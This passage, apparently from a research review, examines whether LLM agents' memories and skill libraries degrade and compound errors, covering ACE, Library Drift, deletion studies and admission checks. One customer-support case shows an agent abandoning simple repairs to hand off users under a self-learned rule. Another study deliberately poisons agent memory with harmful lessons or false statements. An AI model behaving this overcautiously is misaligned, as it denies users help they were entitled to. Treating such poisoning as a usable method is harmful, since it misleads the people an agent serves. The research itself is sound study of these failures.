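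The models thus kept what they would have written anyway and dropped what only the expert had supplied. The dropped items seldom came back. Among SkillsBench items that a model lost in its first rewrite, 6% of those absent from the model's own skills were back by the thirtieth rewrite, compared with 30% of those present in them.

When the researchers restored only the lost items that a model never wrote on its own, agents recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench. Restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4 points. In a reverse test with two models, the researchers deleted a little under a quarter of each original skill. Deleting items that the models never wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting the same number of words of other material raised it by only 0.6 points.

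This may explain why raw records did so well in the ARC-AGI experiments. They keep specific details that a model would not produce from general knowledge and that rewritten lessons tend to drop. An agent that learns from experience may recover such details from later tasks. In Wang and colleagues' EvoGuard runs, where each rewrite drew on a new trajectory, the newest skills did about as well as randomly chosen older ones. But new evidence does not always prevent decline. GPT-5.4's memory got worse even though the model received the correct solutions in every round.

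### ACE and context collapse

The ACE paper, by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ARC-AGI Stream, warned against full rewrites a year before these results. It coined the term "context collapse" for an AppWorld run in which Dynamic Cheatsheet lost nearly all of its memory in a single rewrite and its accuracy fell below the no-memory score. The memory had been helping until that step, so this is a case of sudden loss rather than a gradual build-up of errors.

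ACE prevents such losses by never asking a model to rewrite the whole memory. One model call attempts the task. A second, the Reflector, draws lessons from the trajectory, and a third, the Curator, turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook without changing the text of the other entries. It can also remove near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the entries' meanings.

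In the original tests, ACE scored much higher when it made itemised edits to its memory than when it rewrote the memory in full. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the average of two completion measures was 70.3% with itemised edits and 56.9% with full rewrites, compared with 53.3% without ACE.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well ACE tolerates bad advice. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial reports, they replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to write harmful lessons. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful steps, 77.0% when every tenth step was harmful, and 76.1% when every fifth step was. It fell below the no-memory score of 70.7% only when every step was harmful, dropping to 66.7%. The loss was roughly proportional to the share of harmful steps. This shows that ACE tolerates a good deal of bad advice, but the test can't show whether errors compound,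 because the loss equation predicts a proportional loss for any value of $r$.

Bad feedback also lowered accuracy without any sabotage. When ACE updated its memory during the FiNER test without access to the correct answers, it scored 67.3%, 3.4 points below the same model with no memory. Itemised edits protect old lessons from being rewritten, but they do not stop the agent from adding false ones. The agent reads every bad entry, and those entries can affect the trajectories it learns from next.

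Later tests found this weakness to be serious. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ACE build three playbooks for each of 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. They called a playbook harmful if the agent scored more than 5 points lower with it than without it. Of the first playbooks built in each setting, five helped, two made little difference and four were harmful. In the best result they describe, a playbook raised a model's success rate on ALFWorld from 74.9% to 97.5%. The worst playbook lowered a model's score on AppWorld by 69.6 points.

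The same procedure could produce a helpful or a harmful playbook. In one AppWorld setting, the model scored 78.4% with no playbook and 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with three playbooks that ACE had built from the same tasks. The ACE runs differed only in task order and in the randomness of the model's output. A single run, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about ACE in general. Dynamic Cheatsheet's results also varied widely. On WebShop, one of its playbooks raised a model's score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

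A single plausible rule could cause much of the harm. One of the harmful AppWorld playbooks instructed the agent to always give a concrete answer when it marked a task complete, although many tasks call for no answer. With such rules in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. ACE's Reflector labels each lesson as helpful or harmful after use, and it had labelled this one helpful 123 times and never harmful. Pham and colleagues point out that the Reflector receives only attempts that used the rule, so it cannot compare them with attempts that didn't. When they gave it the specific checks that had failed, instead of a bare pass or fail, it did not write such a rule.

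ACE did well in the original group's later experiments on other models, but not in the ARC-AGI Stream team's comparison. There, with GPT-5.4-mini, its AppWorld score fell 50 points from its peak, the largest fall among the seven memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell 10 points.

ACE's playbook can also grow too large because ACE keeps adding entries. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) capped the playbook at 100 entries because it found that the released code added them without effective pruning. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a run with a different model as Reflector and Curator stopped early because the playbook no longer fitted in the context window.

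Banning all changes to old entries may therefore go too far. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a variant that can revise, merge and delete entries as well as add them. Compared with an add-only version of ACE, it raised final accuracy from 53.6% to 59.7% on FiNER and from 70.0% to 80.5% on Formula, a test of financial calculation. However, its Reflector was also given earlier failures that the system had confirmed against reference answers, so the gain may come as much from that better evidence as from the ability to edit.

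## Does an agent get worse as its skill library grows?

An agent can avoid the damage of rewriting old skills by only adding new ones. But its library then grows, which can hurt the agent in three ways. With more skills to choose from, the agent may pick the wrong one. A skill that was wrong from the start, or has gone out of date, stays in the library and can mislead the agent again. And if the developer limits the library's size, a new skill may replace an old one that still works.

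An agent's score can fall as its skill library grows because the library keeps a harmful skill, the agent chooses the wrong skill, or a size limit removes a good one. Only the first is an error in the memory itself, since the other two can happen even when every skill is perfect. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that errors are building up, unless the researchers can rule out the other two causes.

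### Choosing from a larger library

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how well two models chose from libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) instead reports 78% accuracy with 128 skills and 64% with 256 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the library size at which accuracy drops sharply is uncertain. That size also depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

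An agent can also fail by calling no skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) installed between 1 and 30 skills and recorded which one the agent called. Correct choices fell most between one skill and ten, and with larger libraries, most failures were runs in which the agent called no skill. The agent rarely called the wrong one. An agent that calls no skill performs much as it would without a memory, so this failure loses the benefit of a good library but should not push the agent far below its no-memory baseline.

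Choosing the wrong skill does become common in very large libraries. *SkillZip* (2026) kept the test queries fixed while expanding a library from 200 to 100,000 skills. SkillDAG, a rival retrieval method, picked a similar but incorrect skill 8.5% of the time with 200 skills and 48.2% of the time with 100,000.

A growing library may also gain bad skills faster than good ones, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of quality. In the main experiment of *SkillOps* (2026), the share of degraded skills rose as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills. Three of the agents scored at least as well with the largest library as with the smallest, so some designs can evidently tolerate a library that is both larger and worse. Another agent lost about 4 points for every 1,000 skills added.

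### Bad entries and size limits

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether agents that store records of past tasks do better over time if those records are filtered. Agents that stored every record did worse than agents whose memory never changed, and over long runs they either failed to improve or got worse. Performance kept improving when agents stored only records approved by a human evaluation. Flawed records are a likely cause of the difference, but the unfiltered memories were also larger, which may have made retrieval harder.

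A growing memory did little harm when the agent's experience was cleaner. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld for 100 to 200 tasks and found no sign that the memory was filling with bad entries. Agents with a memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 held-out tasks, compared with 39 for an agent without one.

Reddy then made three quarters of the new entries artificial distractors. With an unlimited memory, the share of relevant entries among the top five retrieved fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. With a memory that kept only the newest 50 entries, it fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. With a size-limited memory that chose what to evict by scoring entries on traits such as past success and frequency of use, it fell only from 16.9% to 16.6%. A size limit that evicts entries by age alone can therefore harm retrieval more than unlimited growth does. These figures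 measure only retrieval, and the agent's success on tasks may not fall as far.

### The Library Drift experiment

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, followed a skill library for 100 rounds. They use the term "library drift" for when accumulated skills make an agent perform worse on a fixed set of tasks than it would with no skills. They attribute this to both bad skills and poor retrieval: skills are added without any test of their value, near-duplicates crowd out useful skills in searches, and stale advice misleads the agent without causing a visible error.

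The tasks came from MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises. The researchers discarded the exercises that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs, then drew 60 for learning and 40 for held-out testing from the rest. For each exercise, a router shortlisted skills by similarity, and the model chose one or none. Another call to the same model, used as a critic, examined the failures. When at least three failures shared a pattern, the model could write a new skill to address it.

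The system retired skills with poor results after 100 uses, kept at most 50 skills active in the library, and gave the model a guide to writing skills in a consistent style. With these measures, the held-out pass rate rose from 0.258 at the start to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The gains below are measured from the first ten rounds to the last ten and averaged over three runs.

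| Version | Gain in held-out pass rate | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules | +0.328 | 50 |
| Skills written but never shown to the agent | +0.002 | 42 |
| Skills chosen by similarity alone | +0.077 | 42 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 50 |
| Earlier and stricter retirement | −0.019 | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | +0.374 | 50 |
| No check for failures already covered by a skill | +0.363 | 50 |
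| Limit of 100 active skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| Writing guide revised every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 |

The researchers never removed the retirement rule or the size limit in any of these versions, so the experiment cannot show whether a library without them would get worse or only fail to improve. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the gain of 0.002 as the result "without governance", but in that version the rules still applied and the agent never saw a skill. That version is a no-memory baseline, and it shows that the agent's score did not drift upward by itself.

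The only version that got worse had too much governance. It could retire a skill after 20 uses, and it ended with two active skills. Its score fell by an average of 0.019, which is less than one exercise out of 40, but it fell slightly in all three runs.

The retirement score helps explain why so few skills survived:

$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

This score measures how often the agent passes when it uses skill $s$, not how much the skill helps. A skill with a pass rate of $p$ scores $2p - 1$. The default rule retires skills that score −0.10 or less (a pass rate of 45% or less), and the stricter rule retires skills with a pass rate of 50% or less. Suppose the agent passes a group of exercises 26% of the time unaided and 40% of the time with a certain skill. Both rules would retire that skill even though it raises the pass rate by 14 percentage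 points.

Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that their default rules keep the pass rate from falling more than 0.35 below the no-skill baseline. The baseline in this experiment was only 0.258, so the guarantee would hold even if the pass rate fell to zero. The proof also wrongly treats the retirement score as the difference a skill makes.

The other versions are more informative about how an agent should choose skills than about how many it should keep. The default router, which could decline to use a skill, assigned one to 73% of the held-out exercises. When the router relied on similarity alone, it assigned one to 98%, and most of the gain disappeared. The study came closest to testing growth when it doubled the library's size limit to 100. The average gain hardly changed, which gives little sign that the larger library was worse, though individual runs ranged from 0.172 to 0.440.

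The 40 held-out exercises may not have been fully separate from the learning process. In the similarity-only version, the critic was called 5,740 times about failed attempts, but the 60 learning exercises allowed only 6,000 attempts in 100 rounds. The agent was passing roughly 30% of held-out exercises by the end, so it is unlikely to have failed nearly all of its learning attempts. Unless the critic judged some attempts more than once, it probably judged failures on held-out exercises too. Its verdicts influence which skills the model writes, so part of the gain may have come from learning on the held-out exercises.

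### Eight hundred tasks the agent had failed

A longer experiment did find a decline. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 800 ALFWorld tasks, periodically freezing the memory and testing it on 134 held-out tasks. They used three models and three memory systems: ReasoningBank, which keeps adding short lessons; SkillOpt, which edits a single document; and Evo-Harness, which sorts lessons into general and topic-specific guidance.

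With Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B's held-out score fell further than it had in shorter runs. With SkillOpt, the score of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B levelled off. Neither result isolates the effect of library growth, because SkillOpt revises its text and Evo-Harness merges or discards some lessons after each batch. The agent attempted each held-out task only once per test, so the scores have a standard error of up to about 4 points, and small differences between tests are weak evidence of a real change.

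The tasks were also unusually hard for these agents. For each model, Zhao and colleagues used only tasks the model had failed three times without memory. The agent updated its memory only after failing, and neither the agent nor the model that wrote the lessons had access to the outcome. A deployed agent would normally succeed at some tasks. When the researchers let Qwen3.5-27B learn from successful attempts at easier tasks, its held-out scores rose more than when it learned from failures.

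Under these conditions, the model often mistook failure for success. In one task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. The lesson it saved described this exhaustive search as a good way to find objects. Annotators reviewed Qwen3.5-27B's ALFWorld lessons and found this kind of mistake in 41.3% of updates with ReasoningBank and 29.9% with Evo-Harness. They also found instructions likely to cause further failures in 35.5% and 36.2% of updates, respectively.

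The agent saved one such instruction during a customer-support task, after a user had trouble finding a phone setting. The rule was to stop troubleshooting and transfer the case to a human after three failed explanations. In a later task, the agent was about to guide a user through a simple repair when it recalled the rule and transferred the case instead. In another, the agent confused the user by describing internal diagnostic commands as menu items, then cited that confusion as a reason to apply the rule. Both tasks failed with repairs still untried.

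Errors could begin to compound this way, with the agent learning from a failure that a bad lesson helped cause. But Zhao and colleagues did not rerun the tasks without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway. They also did not show that these failures led to worse lessons.

An agent may stop improving even if its library contains no false lessons. The researchers built memories that contained only lessons people had checked and found correct. In all five settings, these memories helped the agents solve more of the tasks that the lessons came from. Yet in four of the five, the final score on held-out tasks was no higher than without memory. Many correct lessons were too specific to the original task to help with another.

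### Losing old skills to make room for new ones

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that kept at most 30 skills for solving mathematics problems and evicted the least-used skill when it ran out of room. The agent learned from 500 algebra problems, then 500 in geometry, then 500 in number theory. As the subject changed, it stopped using many older skills, which made them candidates for eviction. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, its algebra score fell as it moved through geometry and number theory.

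The researchers compared this agent with one that merged similar skills and protected those with a good record. After all three subjects, the protected agent scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher on algebra, depending on the model, and 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on geometry. With at most 1,000 test problems per subject, differences this small could be due to chance. The protected agent's largest lead, 2.4 to 2.6 points, was in number theory, which came last, so no later subject could have caused forgetting. Merging skills may therefore help in general, and the lead over the ordinary agent does not measure forgetting.

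In a second experiment, which used the Dynamic Cheatsheet memory, the agent's average score on three earlier subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after it went on to learn geometry. With protection for memories that had worked repeatedly, the score fell only to 83.3%.

Yu and colleagues call these losses "capability erosion", but the losses look like forgetting after a change of tasks, not compounding errors. An evicted algebra skill may have been sound, and the results give no evidence that losing it made the agent's new skills worse.

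### When an early skill is wrong

An early mistake can spread through a small library, even when the tasks stay similar. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 166 office and data-analysis tasks in 20 families. Tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in details such as the industry or file format. The agent starts each family with no skills, attempts the family's eight or nine tasks in order of difficulty, and may add, revise or delete skills after each one.

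Zhao and colleagues conclude from the records of these runs that flawed reasoning in an incorrect early skill often carries over to later tasks. This goes beyond simple accumulation toward compounding, because one error affects a series of later attempts and the updates that follow them. However, they do not report how often this happened, or what the agent would have done if someone had corrected the first skill. Resetting the library for each family also limits any such chain to nine tasks.

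The scores show no general decline. Six of the eleven models solved more tasks with skills than without them, one solved the same number and four solved fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 104 solved tasks to 118. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 87 to 77, and the other three each solved one fewer. With only 166 tasks, even the larger changes could be partly due to chance.

Library size did not reliably predict the result. The three models that wrote the most skills, about five per family, each lost one task. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results of some of these models to "skill inflation", in which a model writes a new skill after almost every task instead of improving an existing one. Yet Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both wrote only about one skill per family, and they had the largest gain and the largest loss. An agent with one skill per family can easily find the right skill,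 but it depends heavily on that skill being correct. The researchers conclude that models differ more in how well they repair bad skills than in how well they write new ones.

### A memory that held up better

Training a model to write better memories can slow the decline. *UMEM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write lessons and decide whether to add or replace them. The model earns a reward when a lesson helps the agent answer the three questions most similar to the one the lesson came from, but not for success on the original question alone.

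The researchers gave agents a stream of tasks without resetting the memory. They compared UMEM with Memp, which stores instructions and scripts from past attempts, and ReMem, which manages its memory as it reasons. UMEM's accuracy declined more slowly than that of the other two, and its lead widened over time. The abstract, however, describes UMEM's progress as "monotonic growth".

Even that decline may only reflect harder tasks later in the stream, because the curves show average accuracy over all tasks so far. *MemGuard* (2026), which reports that success rises as its memory grows, warns that task difficulty affects such averages early in a stream. The gap between methods tested on the same tasks is more informative than the slope of any one curve.

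All three memory systems helped GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, where it solved 61.9% of tasks without memory, 73.1% with ReMem, 77.6% with Memp and 82.8% with UMEM. ReMem declined fastest but still finished above the no-memory score. However, on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, ReMem lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 62% to 15%.

Ye and colleagues also ran the agent through ALFWorld ten times in a row, keeping its memory between passes. UMEM's success rate fluctuated but recovered after each drop, and it stayed above those of the other methods. Because later passes repeated tasks the agent had already seen, this is better evidence that the memory remained usable than that it would help with new tasks.

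Most of UMEM's advantage seems to come from training the model to write lessons, rather than to manage them. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, scores fell by an average of 4.7 points without the writing training, but by only 0.7 without the management training. With Qwen3-8B, the losses were closer, at 3.1 and 2.2 points.

### What the designs share and where they disagree

The more successful designs are meant to keep poor advice from reaching the agent, though at different stages. UMEM trains the writer to produce lessons that work on similar questions, while the Library Drift system lets the router choose none of the skills it finds. Opus 4.6, the most successful model in SkillFlow, kept revising a small number of skills. Each approach can still work when some bad edits get into the library.

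The designs use different rules for deleting skills. Deleting the least-used skill works quickly, but it tends to delete skills for subjects that happen not to come up. The Library Drift system waits until a skill has been used 100 times, which provides better evidence but lets a harmful skill affect many tasks first. Deleting that skill would still leave any other lessons the agent wrote under its influence.

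The results also differ on whether removing duplicates helps. Merging similar skills seemed to help the mathematics agent, but the Library Drift system did at least as well without its checks for overlap. The limits on library size may explain the difference. The mathematics agent had to fit three subjects into 30 skills, so each duplicate could take the place of a useful skill. The Library Drift system could hold 50 skills for 60 learning exercises, which left room for some repetition.

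## Can a faulty lesson outlive its own deletion?

Deleting a faulty lesson does not remove the copies an agent has made of it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced stored items in six memory systems. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items, including summaries and skills drawn from the originals, stayed available to the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that this usually happens because deletion changes one copy of a record but not the summaries made from it.

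A surviving copy of a faulty lesson can keep doing harm, but errors compound only if an old error helps to produce a new one. Two 2026 studies looked for signs of compounding in agents that learn over several rounds.

### How a deleted rule can come back

Suppose an agent's memory contains a rule to check the microwave before the oven. On its next ten heating tasks, the agent goes to the microwave first, succeeds at some of them, and stores the trajectories. A developer then deletes the rule. The next time a model looks for what the successful attempts have in common, it finds the early trip to the microwave and writes the rule again, although it was never given the original. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this "error reproduction", as opposed to the reuse of a stored error.

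Its appendix breaks the process into three probabilities. A model writes each new lesson from a few stored trajectories, and $q$ is the probability that the agent had a harmful lesson in its prompt during at least one of them. If so, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new lesson is harmful too, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system then keeps it. The probability of all three happening is

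$$q \cdot \alpha \cdot \eta$$

A developer can lower any of the three factors, for example by leaving out the affected trajectories or by testing new lessons before keeping them. Models also write harmful lessons from clean trajectories, so a positive product does not by itself show that errors compound. Old errors make new ones more likely only if $\alpha$ is higher than the rate for clean trajectories.

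An error can also pass from one lesson to the next if the model reads its old lessons while writing new ones. In the ARC-AGI experiments, showing GPT-5.4 its old lessons lowered its score by 20 points. Deleting a lesson would not change anything the model had already written after reading it.

Errors can spread even without written lessons. The agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* stored only past tasks and their own answers to them. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's answer followed the stored answer. This could explain why agents that stored every answer did worse than agents with a fixed memory. To check, the researchers replaced the stored answers with correct ones, and concluded that mistakes in old records were spreading to new ones.

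### Ten rounds with four kinds of memory

*More Memory, Worse Agents* compared four memory designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. One stored trajectories, one stored lessons, and one stored both, which the paper calls joint memory. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, stored trajectories and wrote fresh guidance for each task, which it discarded afterward. Each of three models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After every round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks.

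The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved after the tenth round, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
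| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Adding lessons to trajectories lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, by 4.2 points on average across all nine. Lessons lowered Llama's score by an average of 10.4 points and Qwen's by 4.6, but raised Gemma's by 2.4. On ScienceWorld, Gemma did better with joint memory than with any other design, including Anti-Persistence, though its lead over trajectories alone was less than 3 of the 60 test tasks. Without memory, Gemma was also the strongest of the three models and Llama the weakest. Stronger models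 may write better lessons or be better at ignoring bad ones, but three models are too few to tell.

Despite the paper's title, agents usually did better with joint memory than with no memory. The exception was Llama on ScienceWorld, where its score had declined in later rounds. By the end, Llama averaged about one model call per task, compared with about five when it had only trajectories, so it seems to have given up almost immediately. One bad lesson could cause that, so even this decline is weak evidence that errors compounded. All the designs also had the same limit on how much text they could put in the prompt, so lessons may have crowded out useful trajectories.

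A second experiment comes closer to isolating the harm of keeping lessons. Agents using Anti-Persistence wrote guidance for the current task as usual, but in one version they also stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered Llama's score from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen lost 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. The harm could have come from agents rereading the same bad guidance, even if that guidance led to no new errors.

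### Do harmful lessons have harmful parents?

The researchers looked for error reproduction directly by tracing where harmful lessons came from. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was at least 5 points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. They then identified each lesson's parents, the lessons in the agent's prompt during the attempts that the new lesson drew on. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

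Task difficulty could explain this association. An agent retrieves a lesson about a hard chore mostly when it faces that chore, so the lesson will look harmful even if it helps. New lessons drawn from those attempts will be about the same chore and will look harmful for the same reason. The flags are also noisy, since a lesson could be flagged after only three retrievals. The paper does not report how many lessons were in each group, and it acknowledges that the analysis cannot show that any error was inherited.

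The study did not include a causal test, which would run the same tasks with and without a harmful lesson, then compare the new lessons that a model writes from each set of trajectories.

One system in the comparison, AutoRefine, does delete lessons. Every two rounds, it removes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-used skills. It beat the plain lesson memory in two of the nine settings, tied in one and did worse in six. This is consistent with the idea that deletion comes too late, but AutoRefine also writes and retrieves its skills differently, and those differences may explain the results instead.

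### Guidance that lasts for one task

Anti-Persistence keeps two permanent records: the trajectories, and a log of which kind of guidance the agent used on each task and how well it worked. For each new task, it chooses one of four options:

- give the agent past trajectories as they are
- extract action patterns from successful attempts
- write a higher-level plan from successful attempts
- write warnings from failed attempts

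It bases the choice on up to ten similar tasks in its log. Each option gets a score:

$$U = \hat{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the option's average past reward, weighted towards similar and recent tasks, minus a small penalty for the extra model call that writing guidance requires. $N$ is the number of similar tasks found, and $n$ is the number of those on which the agent used this option. The second term favours options the agent has seldom tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.

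In the paper's invented example, the agent must heat an egg and put it on a dining table. It used warnings on two of ten similar tasks, with an average reward of 0.65. With $c = 0.5$, the second term of the score adds 0.54, for a total of 1.19. Using the trajectories directly scores 0.64, so the model reads three failed attempts and writes warnings, including one against heating an object before picking it up. After the task, the system saves the trajectory and the result but discards the warnings.

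Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for trajectories alone. Part of that lead comes from choosing the right kind of guidance. With Qwen on ALFWorld and WebShop, the adaptive choice beat random selection and every fixed kind of guidance tested.

The agent can't reread a warning it has discarded, but that warning has already shaped the trajectory the agent keeps. The researchers acknowledge that a deleted warning could still affect the agent this way, but their audit traced only stored lessons, so it could not measure the effect.

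Vetting lessons before storing them gave mixed results. In a WebShop test with Qwen, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before it entered the lesson memory, and the success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers permanently added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Advice that improves a weak memory may therefore be worse than guidance written for the task at hand, though the researchers did not report how much these results varied between runs.

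### A skill pool that peaked in round 3

The other study found a rise and fall over fewer rounds. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. They divided its 89 tasks into 50 for learning, 14 for checking new skills and 25 for final testing. After each of five rounds on the learning tasks, a model that could see the existing skills wrote new ones from the agent's trajectories. The agent had every accepted skill in its prompt.

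| Round | Accept-all: tasks solved | Skills | With admission check: tasks solved | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With accept-all updating, the agent peaked in round 3 and ended only 2 points above its first-round score. It still finished above the 46% it scored with three simple handwritten skills and no learning.

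Shang and colleagues blame two kinds of contamination. In individual contamination, a skill lowers the success rate by itself. In joint contamination, two skills do no harm separately but conflict when the agent has both. If $R(M)$ is the success rate with skill pool $M$, the gain from adding a set of skills $A$ is

$$g(A) = R(M \cup A) - R(M)$$

Individual contamination means $g$ is negative for one skill. Joint contamination means $g$ is zero or positive for each of two skills but negative for the pair, so testing skills one at a time cannot detect it.

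The 12-point fall after round 3 amounts to six of the 50 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap, but they overstate the noise in comparing rounds because the agent attempted the same tasks three times each round. The fall is probably more than bad luck in testing. But the results track only one pool of skills for each method, and another run could have gone very differently, as repeat runs of ACE did.

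### How much can deletion undo?

Shang and colleagues then removed eight harmful skills from the round-5 pool but kept any later skills derived from them. The score rose from 50% to 52%, a gain of about one task out of 50. More precisely, this recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak, or 14%. Removing the eight skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points.

The researchers conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible", and they express part of the argument as an inequality. Let $s$ be a harmful skill and $\mathrm{desc}(s)$ the later skills written with $s$ in view:

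$$R(M \setminus \{s\}) < R(M \setminus (\{s\} \cup \mathrm{desc}(s)))$$

Shang and colleagues state that removing a harmful skill and its descendants works better than removing the skill alone if at least one descendant inherited the flaw. Whether any descendant did inherit it still needs to be tested. Even if one did, the claim could fail, because the other descendants may be useful and deleting them would lower the score. The model sees the whole pool of skills when it writes a new one, so every skill from a later round counts as a descendant, good or bad.

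Deleting the faulty lesson's descendants as well recovered 5 more points, which gives some support to the idea that they had inherited its fault. But 5 points is only two or three tasks, and the descendants may have been harmful for other reasons.

The case the researchers describe in detail is also inconclusive. A faulty skill about resolving conflicts in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, led to two new skills about merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the faulty skill, the agent still failed four of the seven git test tasks. But with only the handwritten skills, the agent failed 68% of all test tasks, so four failures in seven may be no worse than normal.

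About half of the loss remained after the researchers removed the descendants. They take this as further evidence that the damage is permanent, but the agent's model never changed, so restoring a saved copy of the round-3 skills would fully restore the agent. The remaining loss could come from harmful skills that the researchers did not identify, from having too many skills in the prompt, or partly from a peak score that was high by chance.

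Deleted skills may also have contained something useful. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct record, a corrupted version of it, or no record at all. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. Poor recovery after a deletion therefore does not prove that the error survived elsewhere.

Other experiments have tested deletion more directly. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot with a memory. They compared matching conversations in which the error entered the memory, the user's next question, both or neither. When the error entered both, it raised the share of replies that repeated the falsehood by 58 percentage points in the next turn but only 4 after twelve turns. A second model showed a similar decline.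 The error lasted longer in memory than in the replies.

Xiao and colleagues tried to repair the damage three turns after planting the error. Restoring a clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. So an error can survive a repair that covers only the memory, but restoring the conversation as well removes nearly all of its effect. The experiment used small chatbots in short conversations, and the researchers tracked only the planted error, so they would have missed any new errors it caused.

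Complete deletion also worked for an agent that had acquired a false belief by itself. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026), 13 agents each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. One agent wrote down that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief from its lessons and its log of events, the agent built significantly taller towers. Another agent corrected a false belief without help. It had recorded that it could not place a certain rock, but later tried from a higher spot and succeeded.

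An agent can fail again after faulty records are deleted, even if it has inherited no error from them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, planted faulty records in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. Their repair method deleted these records and reran the steps that depended on them, which corrected the agent's answer in 85.3% of cases. When the agent faced the same request again with the repaired memory, it failed in 26.6% of those corrected cases. But almost all the memories derived from the faulty records also had independent support, and none met the method's criteria for disabling. Wiping the entire memory removed all faulty text, yet the agent still failed on the repeated request in 19.7% of the cases that wiping had corrected. Some of these failures probably reflect missing information or chance.

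### Checking skills before the agent sees them

If deletion is unreliable, a developer can try to keep harmful skills from being added. Shang and colleagues built a two-stage admission check for new skills. Every new skill starts in storage that neither the agent nor the model that writes skills can access.

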